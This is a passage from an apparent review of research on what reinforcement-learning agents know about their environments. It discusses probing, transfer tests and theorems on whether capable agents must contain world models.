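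The researchers used a Kohonen network instead of a linear probe. This is a sheet of reference points that is fitted to the recorded activations, without labels, so that neighbouring points cover similar activations. The researchers then assigned each recorded moment to its nearest reference point and calculated how often a given property, such as holding an object, was true at each point. They counted a property as represented if these frequencies predicted it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy when the property is true and the accuracy when it is false, so guessing gives 50% and the 80% threshold corresponds to a recovery of 0.6.

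The memory and the part that combines memory and goal both represented whether the episode was in its early stage and whether the agent was holding an object. The network also represented whether the goal was currently satisfied. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it had to work this out by comparing what it saw with its goal. The number of options in the goal was readable in the part that encodes goals but not in the part that combines goal and memory.

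None of the three parts represented the state of all the relations in the goal. For example, if an agent could earn reward either by holding the purple sphere or by standing near the black cube, and it was heading for the sphere, its activations would not reliably show whether it was near the cube. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent has a very good but focused understanding of the world, limited mainly to the option it is following.

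Training on many goals made more facts relevant over the course of training, but not necessarily at any one moment. The agent had to learn to recognise every kind of object and relation, because any of them might appear in a goal. But in each episode it had its goal from the start, and the goal never changed. It could therefore store the ability to recognise a black cube in its weights without keeping a record of where a particular black cube was.

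The negative result is weaker than the positive ones, though. A Kohonen network groups moments by the overall similarity of their activations, so it can miss a fact that affects only a few activations, which a linear probe trained on labels might detect. Stooke and colleagues also didn't probe an untrained network or an agent trained on one goal. The agent also learned from more than reward. Each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the one before, and the network contains a component that predicts which relations hold. Such a component normally needs its own training objective.

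#### Changing the goal halfway

A behavioural test supports the idea that the agent kept little information for other purposes. In 500 tasks with simple goals, Stooke and colleagues let the agent play for half the length of a normal episode, then gave it a new goal. The agent scored almost the same whether or not they erased its memory when the goal changed.

The agent had never seen a goal change and coped well, which the researchers present as a sign of robustness. But the agent with its memory intact had already spent 450 steps in that world, so it should have had a head start on the new goal if it remembered where things were. It seems to have had almost none. It may have stored the locations without learning to use them after a goal change, or the tasks may have been too easy for a head start to matter. Probing for the positions of objects outside the first goal, just before the change,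 would help decide between these explanations.

#### Games the agent had never played

The agent applied what it had stored in its weights to new games. It earned at least some reward in every held-out evaluation task that a human could solve, and it could play versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag that it had not trained on.

The agent failed when a new task depended on a fact that training had never made relevant. In one hand-made task, it had to build a ramp over a chasm to reach an object, but it fell in and got stuck. No world in its training had contained a place a player couldn't escape, so it had never had a reason to learn about such traps. It also failed to lead another player to a particular floor, although that player was programmed to follow it. To succeed, it would have had to experiment to find out what the other player was trying to do.

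The agent learned an easy version of this last task after a further 100 million steps of training, which took about half an hour. Across a set of hand-made tasks, it reached about 39% of the highest conceivable score before such extra training and 77% after it. A new agent trained for the same half hour reached 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks. The earlier training was therefore useful, but it was much longer as well as much broader, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Like the transfer tests that other researchers ran on hide-and-seek agents, the comparison also measures what helps an agent learn rather than what the agent represents.

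### When colour and shape earn nothing

Das and colleagues decoded answers to English questions from an agent's internal state. Their agents had varied surroundings but only one goal. Each episode took place in an L-shaped room with a random selection of objects, drawn from 50 kinds in 10 colours. The agent earned 1 point for each object it reached for the first time. Once it had visited them all, it could earn points for every object again.

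The reward is the same for a red chair as for a blue table. An agent might use colours to remember which objects it has already visited, but otherwise they don't affect reward. Of the studies in this group, this one therefore comes closest to testing for surplus knowledge.

Das and colleagues compared an agent trained on reward alone with two agents that also had a predictive auxiliary loss. One loss, action-conditional CPC, trains the agent to tell its own future observations from those from other episodes. The other, SimCore, trains it to generate its future observations pixel by pixel. The researchers froze each agent's internal state at the end of an episode and decoded answers from it. As a baseline, they trained a version that received questions but only blank images, to measure how often guessing likely answers succeeds. As an upper reference, they trained an agent directly on the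 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Question only | Reward only | Reward and CPC | Reward and SimCore | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Is there a chair? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
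| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many red objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| All question types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The reward-only agent had visited every object in the room more than once, yet a decoder given its internal state answered questions about colour, shape and position no better than one given only the question. Adding layers to the decoder did not help. The agent trained on answers shows that the network can hold this information, so the reward-only result is good evidence that reward training did not preserve it. Das and colleagues found the same pattern in a second environment, with different objects and a rectangular room.

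The exception was counting, where the reward-only agent beat the baseline by 10 and 14 points on the two questions. This may be because the total number of objects in a room determines how soon they give reward again, so an agent that kept track of its progress would have some information about the total. Rooms with more objects usually have more red ones and more chairs, so this would give it some of the information needed to guess those counts too.

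The SimCore agent's answers show that an agent of this kind can know more than its reward requires, but the extra knowledge came from the auxiliary loss. To generate an image of the chair it is about to see, the agent has to remember the chair's colour. The CPC agent's task is easier because it can often tell its own room from another by a few conspicuous features, and probes of its internal state answered most questions no better than probes of the reward-only agent's. Both predictive agents earned more reward than the reward-only agent, so that gain evidently didn't depend on remembering colours.

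Every room was different, but the reward never depended on an object's colour. Varying the rooms therefore wasn't enough to make the reward-trained agent remember what it saw.

### Several needs at once

In survival games, an agent can't pursue one goal for a whole episode, because hunger, thirst and predators interrupt it. Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, adds 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each achievement, gains 0.1 whenever its health rises, and loses 0.1 whenever its health falls.

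Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent in Crafter for 10 billion steps. They then edited its observations one feature at a time and recorded how its value function responded, rather than probing its activations. They took 3,483 moments when the agent was about to mine its first diamond and made versions of each without the diamond, without the iron pickaxe and with neither. If the value function reflects the rule that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, the original scene should have the highest value of the four. It did in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% if the order were random. The same test for iron and the stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.7% of cases. The value function also rated a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for an achievement, above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

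The diamond test does not fully establish that the agent's value function represents a pickaxe as necessary for mining a diamond. A value function that added a fixed bonus for each item would also rank the scene with both highest. This is unlikely here, because extra items usually lowered the agent's predicted value, but a direct test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when there is a diamond to mine. Naderi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for water and food. In 82% of cases, a visible lake added the most value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The figure for cows and hunger was 83%.

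Extra items lowered the predicted value because each achievement gives a reward only once. The agent has no memory, so its inventory is its best record of what it has already collected. The researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late scene from the same episode. In 89% of episodes, both scenes had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one.

The agent also learned an unintended fact, that walking into lava ends the episode without a loss of points. It ended 69% of its episodes this way, nearly always when food, water or energy was almost gone and it was likely to lose health, which would have lost it points. An agent that Naderi and colleagues trained with a 2-point penalty for dying did not do this.

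All of these facts help to predict reward. The method was unlikely to find any that don't, because editing a fact that has no effect on future reward should leave the agent's value estimate unchanged, even if its activations represent that fact. The study is therefore good evidence that the agent, or at least its value function, uses the facts it found, but it can't show whether the agent also represents facts that don't help to predict reward. It also covers only one training run and has no comparison agent trained on fewer achievements.

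#### Where am I?

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, did look inside a survival agent. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees only 9 by 11 at a time. It has to find lakes and wandering cows, avoid predators and sleep. At each step its reward is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

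where sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The agent earns 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. Position does not appear in the formula, but an agent that wants to return to a lake needs some way to find it again.

Linear probes on the hidden state could predict the agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, better than a baseline based on how far the agent usually moves. However, training also included an auxiliary loss for predicting the agent's present position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without this loss, the probes did no better than chance.

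The agents without the loss also earned less reward in large arenas, though not in small ones. As the hypothesis about breadth predicts, position mattered more to reward in a bigger world. But contrary to the hypothesis, training on reward did not then lead the agents to represent their position in a form the probes could decode. Like the agents in Allchin's harder automata, they missed information that would have earned them more reward.

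The agents may have known their surroundings in some other form. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that removing the loss hardly changed how the agents moved, and an agent can find its way from one landmark to the next without knowing how far away its starting point is. The researchers couldn't test this, because they had no record of where the trees, rocks and lakes were.

They also analysed 7,978 occasions when their main agents returned to a feeding place. The agents tended to choose places where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators, and which they had visited more recently. This suggests that they remembered something about each place, but the analysis did not include distance, and the place an agent visited last is often the nearest.

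Removing 90% of the connections in the agent's recurrent network made the agent's position slightly easier to decode. These networks were trained directly on position, so the result is compatible with the idea that small networks lose surplus knowledge first, because position wasn't surplus.

### Was it the breadth?

None of these studies probed two agents that differed only in how many tasks they had trained on. The closest pair comes from Jaderberg and colleagues, who trained some agents only on fetch, a version of Capture the Flag without opponents, and others of the same design only on the full game. At fetch, the specialists scored 44 flags per match and the agents trained on the full game scored 37. Jaderberg and colleagues did not compare the two groups' activations. Probes could have shown whether the fetch specialists lacked information that is useful only in the full game, such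 as whether their own flag is safe.

The robot hand's policies differed in how varied their training was, but also in how long it lasted. Each policy learned a single task, so the variety was in the world rather than the goals.

Whether an agent learns its goal in advance may matter as much as how many goals it has. An XLand agent knows at the start of an episode which relations will pay, and can ignore the others until the episode ends. In Capture the Flag, an agent that is attacking may have to defend a moment later, so information about its own base is worth keeping. Probes found a wide range of facts in the Capture the Flag agent and a narrow focus in the XLand agent, as this would predict, although the two studies used different probes and asked different questions. One could test the idea in XLand by training one agent with fixed goals and another with goals that change without warning.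 (Theorems about agents that can reach many goals concern a related question, what such an agent must know about the effects of its actions.)

To isolate the effect of training on many goals, a researcher could train two copies of the same network in the same generated worlds for the same number of steps, giving one copy a single goal and the other that goal plus many more. The researcher would then run both on the same recorded episodes and probe them for facts relevant to the shared goal, facts relevant only to the additional goals, and facts relevant to no goal, such as the artwork on the walls. If training on many goals works by making more facts relevant, probes should be more accurate on the second agent only for facts relevant to its additional goals. If they were also more accurate for the artwork, relevance could not be the whole explanation.

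## Can agents use what they know for tasks they were never rewarded for?

Transfer is a stricter test than probing, because the agent itself has to do something new with what it knows. For the door agent from the first section, the test would be to switch its reward from opening the door to putting the key on the windowsill. The XLand agent showed little sign of using its memory in this way when its goal changed halfway through an episode.

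The agent usually needs more training to find out what the new reward is for, and this training can also teach it things it didn't know. If it puts the key on the windowsill after a million more steps, it may have learned to find keys during those steps. The simplest control is to train a network with random weights on the windowsill task for just as long. If the door agent learns faster than this network, its earlier training helped.

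The door agent may have learned only how to walk without hitting the furniture. To check this, the researcher can train a third agent in the same room on a different objective before moving it to the windowsill task. A common choice is curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely met. If the curious agent then learns the windowsill task as fast as the door agent, the benefit came from time spent in the room and had little to do with the reward for opening doors.

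The researcher also has to decide which weights can change. If the old network stays frozen and only a small new part learns, the test is close to a probe. If all the weights can change, the agent can also reuse skills, but it is harder to separate old knowledge from new. Poor results are ambiguous too, because long training on one task can make a network slower to learn from further training. An agent can know more than an untrained network and still learn the new task more slowly.

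### Hide-and-seek agents with other jobs

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) used all of these controls on agents that had learned to play hide-and-seek. Two teams play in a simulated arena with walls, plus boxes and ramps that the agents can move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders gain a point if no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite reward. The reward depends on boxes and ramps only when they block or open a line of sight.

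The agents nevertheless went through six phases of strategy, each responding to the one before. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach first. The policy learned from the game's reward without auxiliary losses, so this is a cleaner test than most in the previous section.

Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five new tasks with the same actions and kinds of objects. They compared these agents with networks that started from random weights and with agents first trained on a curiosity reward, which was based on counts of how often an agent had been in each kind of state.

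| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind a wall, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
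| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of up to four marked places | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final level as random weights, reached slightly more slowly |

In four of the tasks, the researchers replaced the network's last layer and let training adjust all the weights. In Object Counting, the agent can't move and only watches. For this task, they froze the policy and trained only a classifier on its hidden state, so it is really a probe.

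The Shelter Construction result is the most surprising because the hiders had already built many shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect the agents' skills were entangled, meaning the network had learned them in a form that further training can't easily separate and reuse. For instance, the shelter-building routine might depend on where the seekers are, and the new task has no seekers. They conjecture that the three successes came from reusing the network's learned representations, and that doing better on the other two tasks would have required reusing skills.

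This explanation fits Shelter Construction better than it fits Object Counting, which requires no skill. A simpler explanation for the counting result is that hide-and-seek agents often benefit from knowing where a particular box or ramp is, but seldom from knowing how many boxes are behind a wall. Shelter Construction may also have been too easy for earlier training to help much, since networks that started with random weights reached the same final level.

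Baker and colleagues also tested copies of the agents from each phase of hide-and-seek. Later copies did better on tasks that required finding the way back or remembering which boxes they had visited, so their memory seems to have improved as the game became harder. Performance on the two building tasks showed no such trend, and performance on Object Counting changed from phase to phase without a lasting gain. If competition were gradually teaching the agents general facts about objects, they should have improved at the building tasks too.

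The gains are real but small, and each comparison rests on three training runs. The curiosity control is relevant here too, because its agents had encountered the same objects without any opponents. What a curious agent learns depends on which features of the world it counts, so counting different features might have narrowed or widened the gap.

### Learning to see by hiding things

The hide-and-seek agents received the positions of visible objects as numbers, so they never had to learn to interpret what they see. Agents that play Cache must learn this because they work from images. In this variant of hide-and-seek, one agent hides an object in a realistic simulated home and another looks for it.

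In tests, the trained agents' representations carried information about object permanence (that an object still exists when something covers it), free space, and containment (whether one thing is inside another). The features the agents learned for single images were also useful for standard vision tasks, such as estimating how far away things are. Vision networks usually learn such features from photographs that people have labelled, but the hiding game used no labelled pictures.

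All three kinds of fact help an agent to win. To hide a cup, it has to find a space that the cup fits into and judge whether the cup will still be visible there. These are therefore indirectly relevant variables, and both expectations in the first section predict that the agents would represent them. Reusing the image features for a different purpose goes further. But this required new components trained on labelled examples, so it shows that the information was available in a general form, not that the agents could have acted on it.

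The Cache agents were also trained with self-supervised losses in addition to reward. One of these losses concerned how an action changes what the agent sees, and such a loss trains a network to represent depth and solid objects whether or not doing so helps it win. Das and colleagues found that almost everything their agent could report about colours and shapes came from a predictive loss, so it would be unsafe to assume that the game alone produced the Cache agents' features. Testing this would require a comparison with a Cache agent trained without the extra losses.

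### Atari games made easier

Unlike the hide-and-seek tests, which changed only the goal, another group of experiments keeps the goal and changes the world, often by making it easier. A person who understands a game should adapt to such changes immediately.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents playing Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, learned to position their own paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An agent can win this way because the computer opponent always moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, which makes the paddle's height a good guide to the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played much worse.

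Maps of which pixels influence the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle. Only a change to the game revealed this. The opponent's paddle was a reliable clue throughout training, and nothing in the reward favoured an agent that ignored it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures across many games using HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations on Atari games. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting bytes in the console's memory while the game runs, the same memory from which AtariARI copies its labels. One variation of Pong checks the byte for the ball's horizontal speed and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The opponent is then no harder to beat, but its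 paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

Other variations stop all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. In Frostbite, the drifting ice blocks are lined up and held still. One variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

The researchers tested agents, trained with several standard methods, on 15 games and one variation of each. About 130 people played the same variations. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. In 13 games, people scored higher on the variation than on the original. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that never stop chasing the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Among the methods that learn directly from pixels, IMPALA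 held up best, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

#### How much the failures prove

These figures overstate the difference between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail on simplified games in general. The people had more practice by the time they reached the variation and could keep learning as they played it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. The people also already had a lifetime of experience with solid objects. None of this explains why an agent should get worse when the cars stop moving, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

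*HackAtari* (2024), the first paper on the benchmark, reports that agents can learn from the altered games when they train on them. The failures therefore aren't due to the games being unplayable. Standard methods can produce suitable policies for the altered games, but training on the original games didn't produce them.

Some drops in performance may reflect what the agents had learned to pursue more than what they knew. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey, but she also scores points for punching the monkeys that attack her. Trained agents concentrate on the punching. One variation removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, which leaves a safe route to the joey but takes away the agents' main source of points. An agent that knew exactly where the joey was could still do badly there, because it had been rewarded mainly for punching monkeys.

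IMPALA is a partial exception, since its average score on a wider set of variations stayed above that of expert humans. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how it collects data and updates its policy may be responsible. But they note elsewhere that changing the architecture mattered more than changing the algorithm, and IMPALA also used a more complex network than the other agents. The comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

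They also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Unsurprisingly, changes of colour hardly affected these agents. Those that choose their actions with decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game plays still caused large drops in all the agents given object lists. Giving an agent the ball's position as a separate number doesn't stop it from relying on the position of the opponent's paddle.

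Blüml and colleagues conclude, against the hypothesis of Silver and his co-authors, that reward alone is not enough to build agents that truly understand. But that hypothesis concerns rich environments, and a single Atari game with a predictable opponent isn't one. Blüml and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against a weaker assumption, that an agent which plays a game at human level must have learned the facts a human would use to play it.

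#### Would more variety help?

One remedy is to vary the game during training so that shortcuts stop working. If the opponent in Pong sometimes stood still, the agent couldn't rely on the opponent's paddle and would have to watch the ball to earn reward. The experiments with blind navigators and XLand support this idea, since agents that trained in many worlds could handle new ones.

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. Its agents slide the pieces of a scrambled picture around a grid until the picture is complete. The rules are the same for every picture. Agents that solved the puzzle perfectly with their training pictures failed with new ones. Training on more pictures did not fix this, and performance often fell as the number of pictures grew.

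An agent trained on a few pictures can memorise where each piece belongs. With many pictures, memorising gets harder and the general method of matching the edges of neighbouring pieces becomes more useful, but the agent may still not discover it. Similarly, agents in Allchin's harder automata mostly failed to learn the hidden state, though learning it would have earned them more reward.

### Where did the food go?

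The hide-and-seek and Cache results both show object permanence as information that a new component could read. Psychologists usually test for it through behaviour. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines an agent as having object permanence if it behaves as though objects still exist when it can't perceive them.

*The Animal-AI Environment* lets researchers give reward-trained agents tests of this kind. In its 2019 version, agents train in a small arena with seven classes of objects, then face unfamiliar tasks adapted from research on animal cognition. The testbed described in the 2023 version has 900 tasks in 10 levels. In the eighth level, objects that the agent should seek or avoid disappear behind other objects, and the agent has to act based on where they went.

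Such tasks are easy to pass for the wrong reason. If food disappears just behind a screen, an agent that walks to the last place it saw the food will find it, even if it doesn't know the food is still there. An agent that does know this can still fail because it steers badly. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) therefore assembled a larger set of tests in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the Animal-AI environment*. *Inferring Capabilities* used these tests to check a statistical method for telling real ability from imitation. It tried the method on 30 artificial test cases. These included "fraudsters", which imitate object permanence through sophisticated behaviour, and agents that have object permanence but are weak at something else.

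A later experiment in the same environment compared human children with agents trained using PPO and DreamerV3, agents that acted at random, and agents that followed hand-written rules. All took three kinds of object-permanence task, plus control tasks that required similar abilities but had no hidden objects. The children did well throughout. The trained agents had mixed results, and their pattern of successes and failures across the object-permanence and control tasks gave no sign of robust object permanence.

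DreamerV3's result is more informative because the agent has a recurrent memory, which lets it retain information about hidden objects, and learns to reconstruct what it sees, which gives it a training signal beyond reward. Its activations may still contain the position of food behind a screen. Linear probes run during the same tasks could show whether the agent loses track of the food or keeps track of it but doesn't act on it.

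Object permanence was clearly useful in Cache, a game entirely about things that are out of sight. Whether it was useful to the Animal-AI agents depends on how often their training made them look for something hidden, and how often a simpler habit, such as going to where the object was last visible, would have worked as well.

### What separates success from failure

The successes and failures differ in two respects. Most of the successes came from agents that trained further on the new task, or from new components that learned to read an agent's activations. In the Atari tests, agents had to handle the changes immediately, with their weights fixed. The hide-and-seek tests also changed the goal but not the objects or physics, while the Atari tests did the opposite. These results therefore don't show that hide-and-seek taught more general knowledge than Pong.

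Further training isn't always necessary, since the XLand agent played new games immediately. But it received a description of its goal as an input and had practised following such descriptions in millions of tasks, whereas the Pong agent had practised only one task. An agent that can't be told about a new goal can't apply its knowledge to that goal unless someone else does the planning, for example by using a model of the world extracted from the agent's choices.

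Within these limits, whether an agent can reuse knowledge for a new task seems to depend on whether it needed that knowledge to earn its original reward. Hide-and-seek is hard to play well without remembering where things are, and that memory helped agents find boxes and return to a starting point. The Pong agent could easily win without tracking the ball directly, and KataGo could beat copies of itself without a sound understanding of encircled groups. Both agents could rely on something else in their training environment in place of the missing knowledge, and they failed when that substitute was gone.

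Shelter Construction doesn't fit this pattern, because hide-and-seek rewarded building shelters. This exception suggests a second condition, that the network must store the knowledge in a form that can be separated from the old task. The evidence for this condition is weaker, since it rests on one task and an explanation that Baker and colleagues offer as a conjecture.

Briefly training the Pong agent further against the opponent that stands still would help to separate the two conditions. If the agent recovered much faster than a new network learns the game, and faster than an agent first trained in Pong with a curiosity reward, its activations probably contained usable information about the ball that its policy had not drawn on. If it took as long as a new network, it had either never learned to track the ball or learned to do so in a form that further training couldn't use. A probe for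 the ball's height could tell these apart if it were trained on games where the opponent's paddle gives no clue to that height.

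## Can it be proved that a capable agent must know its world?

Each experiment so far has shown what particular agents learned in particular worlds. Several recent theorems imply more generally that any agent that does well enough at enough goals must have learned how its world works, whatever its architecture or training. If the theorems apply to real agents, a researcher could infer what an agent knows from its performance, without a probe.

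### Different worlds with the same values

The main obstacle to proving that a capable agent must know its world is value equivalence, which the first section introduced as a convenience for planners. The same values can fit several different worlds, which makes it hard to work out what an agent knows.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a maze in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, a place d steps from the goal has a value of γ^d, so two places at the same distance have the same value. The agent's Q-values indicate which actions bring it closer to the goal, but not always where those actions lead.

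Suppose a chute leads into a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It always drops the agent into the same cell, which is either cell 1 or cell 5. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each step of delay multiplies this by 0.9. If the goal is in cell 3, the agent lands two steps away from it in both cases, so entering the chute has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81. An observer who knew all the agent's Q-values for this goal still couldn't tell where the chute leads.

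Now suppose that in some episodes the goal is in cell 2 instead. Landing in cell 1 is then worth 0.9 and landing in cell 5 is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the Q-value for entering the chute shows which of the two cells the chute leads to. The table gives the value of landing in each cell.

| Landing cell | Goal in cell 3 | Goal in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
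| 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

No two rows are the same, so these two goals would identify the landing cell even if it could be any of the five. A single goal in cell 1 would also have been enough, because every cell is at a different distance from it. Changing the discount would not have helped with the goal in cell 3, because cells 1 and 5 are equally far from it. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that, in some worlds, the Q-values for a single reward formula don't identify the world even if an observer has them for every policy and every discount.

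*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that requiring a model to support more policies and value functions narrows the set of equivalent models, eventually leaving only the true one. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, |S| value functions and |A| policies are enough, provided they differ sufficiently from one another. A value function that is a weighted sum of others in the set rules out no additional models. This result concerns models that a designer might train for planning, and does not establish whether an agent without a separate model has learned the true model anyway.

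### Reading a world from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, a capable agent must know its world. Their proof uses only the agent's choices, not its values.

The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must observe the current state in full. The probabilities of the next states must depend only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities must never change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other.

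The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions by a fixed rule with no randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going down the chute and then reaching cell 2, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to a given depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

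To see how choices can reveal probabilities, suppose that the chute now drops the agent into cell 1 with probability 0.7 and into cell 5 otherwise, and that a ladder leads back to the top. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- go down the chute ten times and land in cell 1 at most r times
- go down the chute ten times and land in cell 1 more than r times

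The agent commits to one of these with its first action, and after that the result depends only on the chute. The researcher repeats the test for different values of r. When r is 6, the chance of landing in cell 1 more than six times is 0.65, so the best choice is "more than". When r is 7, the chance of landing there at most seven times is 0.62, so the best choice is "at most". A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most" at 7 out of 10, and the researcher estimates the probability as 0.7 without watching a single trip down the chute.

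A less capable agent might switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because at any other point the wrong choice would have less than half the best possible chance of success. The theorem gives a general limit on the error:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. Ten trips make a goal of depth 21, because each trip counts as two sub-goals and the opening choice as one. For a perfect agent and a P of 0.7, the error is then at most about 0.14. With a thousand trips, it is at most about 0.014. A large enough n outweighs any failure rate below 1, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it maintains that failure rate on very deep goals.

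The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the chute led to cell 1 only 1% of the time, the limit for a perfect agent and a hundred trips would also be about 0.01. At that depth, we can hardly use the theorem to distinguish an agent that has learned about the rare landing from one that has not.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, using longer recordings to make some agents more capable. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 4%. The theorem would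 predict similar scaling for agents that meet its assumptions. So in small worlds, the method can work even when agents fail completely at some goals. But the agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence about the extraction method than about what agents learn by pursuing reward.

#### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful limit when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for agents concerned only with immediate outcomes. Suppose there are two chutes, and the agent's goal is to be in cell 1 on the next step. It needs to know which chute is more likely to lead there, but not how likely. An agent that always picks the left chute is optimal whether that chute leads to cell 1 in 90% of cases or 20%, as long as the right one is worse, so its choices can't reveal the probability.

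The good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, has a similar gap. It was supposed to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, such a controller follows a fixed rule. The rule could be to take the same action in every situation, which requires no knowledge of the system.

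### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often choose their actions partly at random, and they rarely observe the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that act randomly, the method works only if the failure rate is below one half, and the error is larger. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between "at most" and "more than" would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would carry no information about the chute. For a thousand trips and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit in the chute example rises from about 0.015 to 0.020.

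Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act randomly. Suppose the agent can choose between landing in cell 1 three times in a row and landing in cell 5 once. If P is 0.7, the chances are 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 and 0.30, so a perfect agent chooses cell 1. If cell 1 requires four landings in a row, its chance falls to 0.24, and the agent chooses cell 5 instead. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72, and longer runs narrow the range.

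The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it could never find out where it was. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, even though the agent sees only observations. After the first choice, an agent in this proof can do no better than move at random until it has made enough trips. It can succeed without ever knowing that it has. It only needs to know which outcome is more likely, and its first choice reveals this.

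Cifuentes notes two ways the result could fail. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. It might also fail if the agent lost reward for taking longer, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. Most of the agents in earlier sections received rewards that depended on what happened in the world, whether or not they saw it, but nearly all of them also had a reason to hurry.

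#### Bets about what comes next

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states by using tests about future observations. The agent bets on whether a certain event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, the margin m is the distance between p and ½. The agent's failure rate on that bet is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability that it bets the wrong way. For an event with probability 0.75, m is 0.25, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can bet the wrong way at most 15% of the time. When p is exactly ½, a wrong bet costs nothing, and good performance requires no knowledge.

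So if two histories call for opposite bets by a clear margin, an agent that bets well must remember them differently. This memory resembles the belief that Lambrechts and colleagues found in their agents' hidden states, but here good performance requires some memory of this kind. The proof doesn't recover the probabilities of the world's hidden states, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations.

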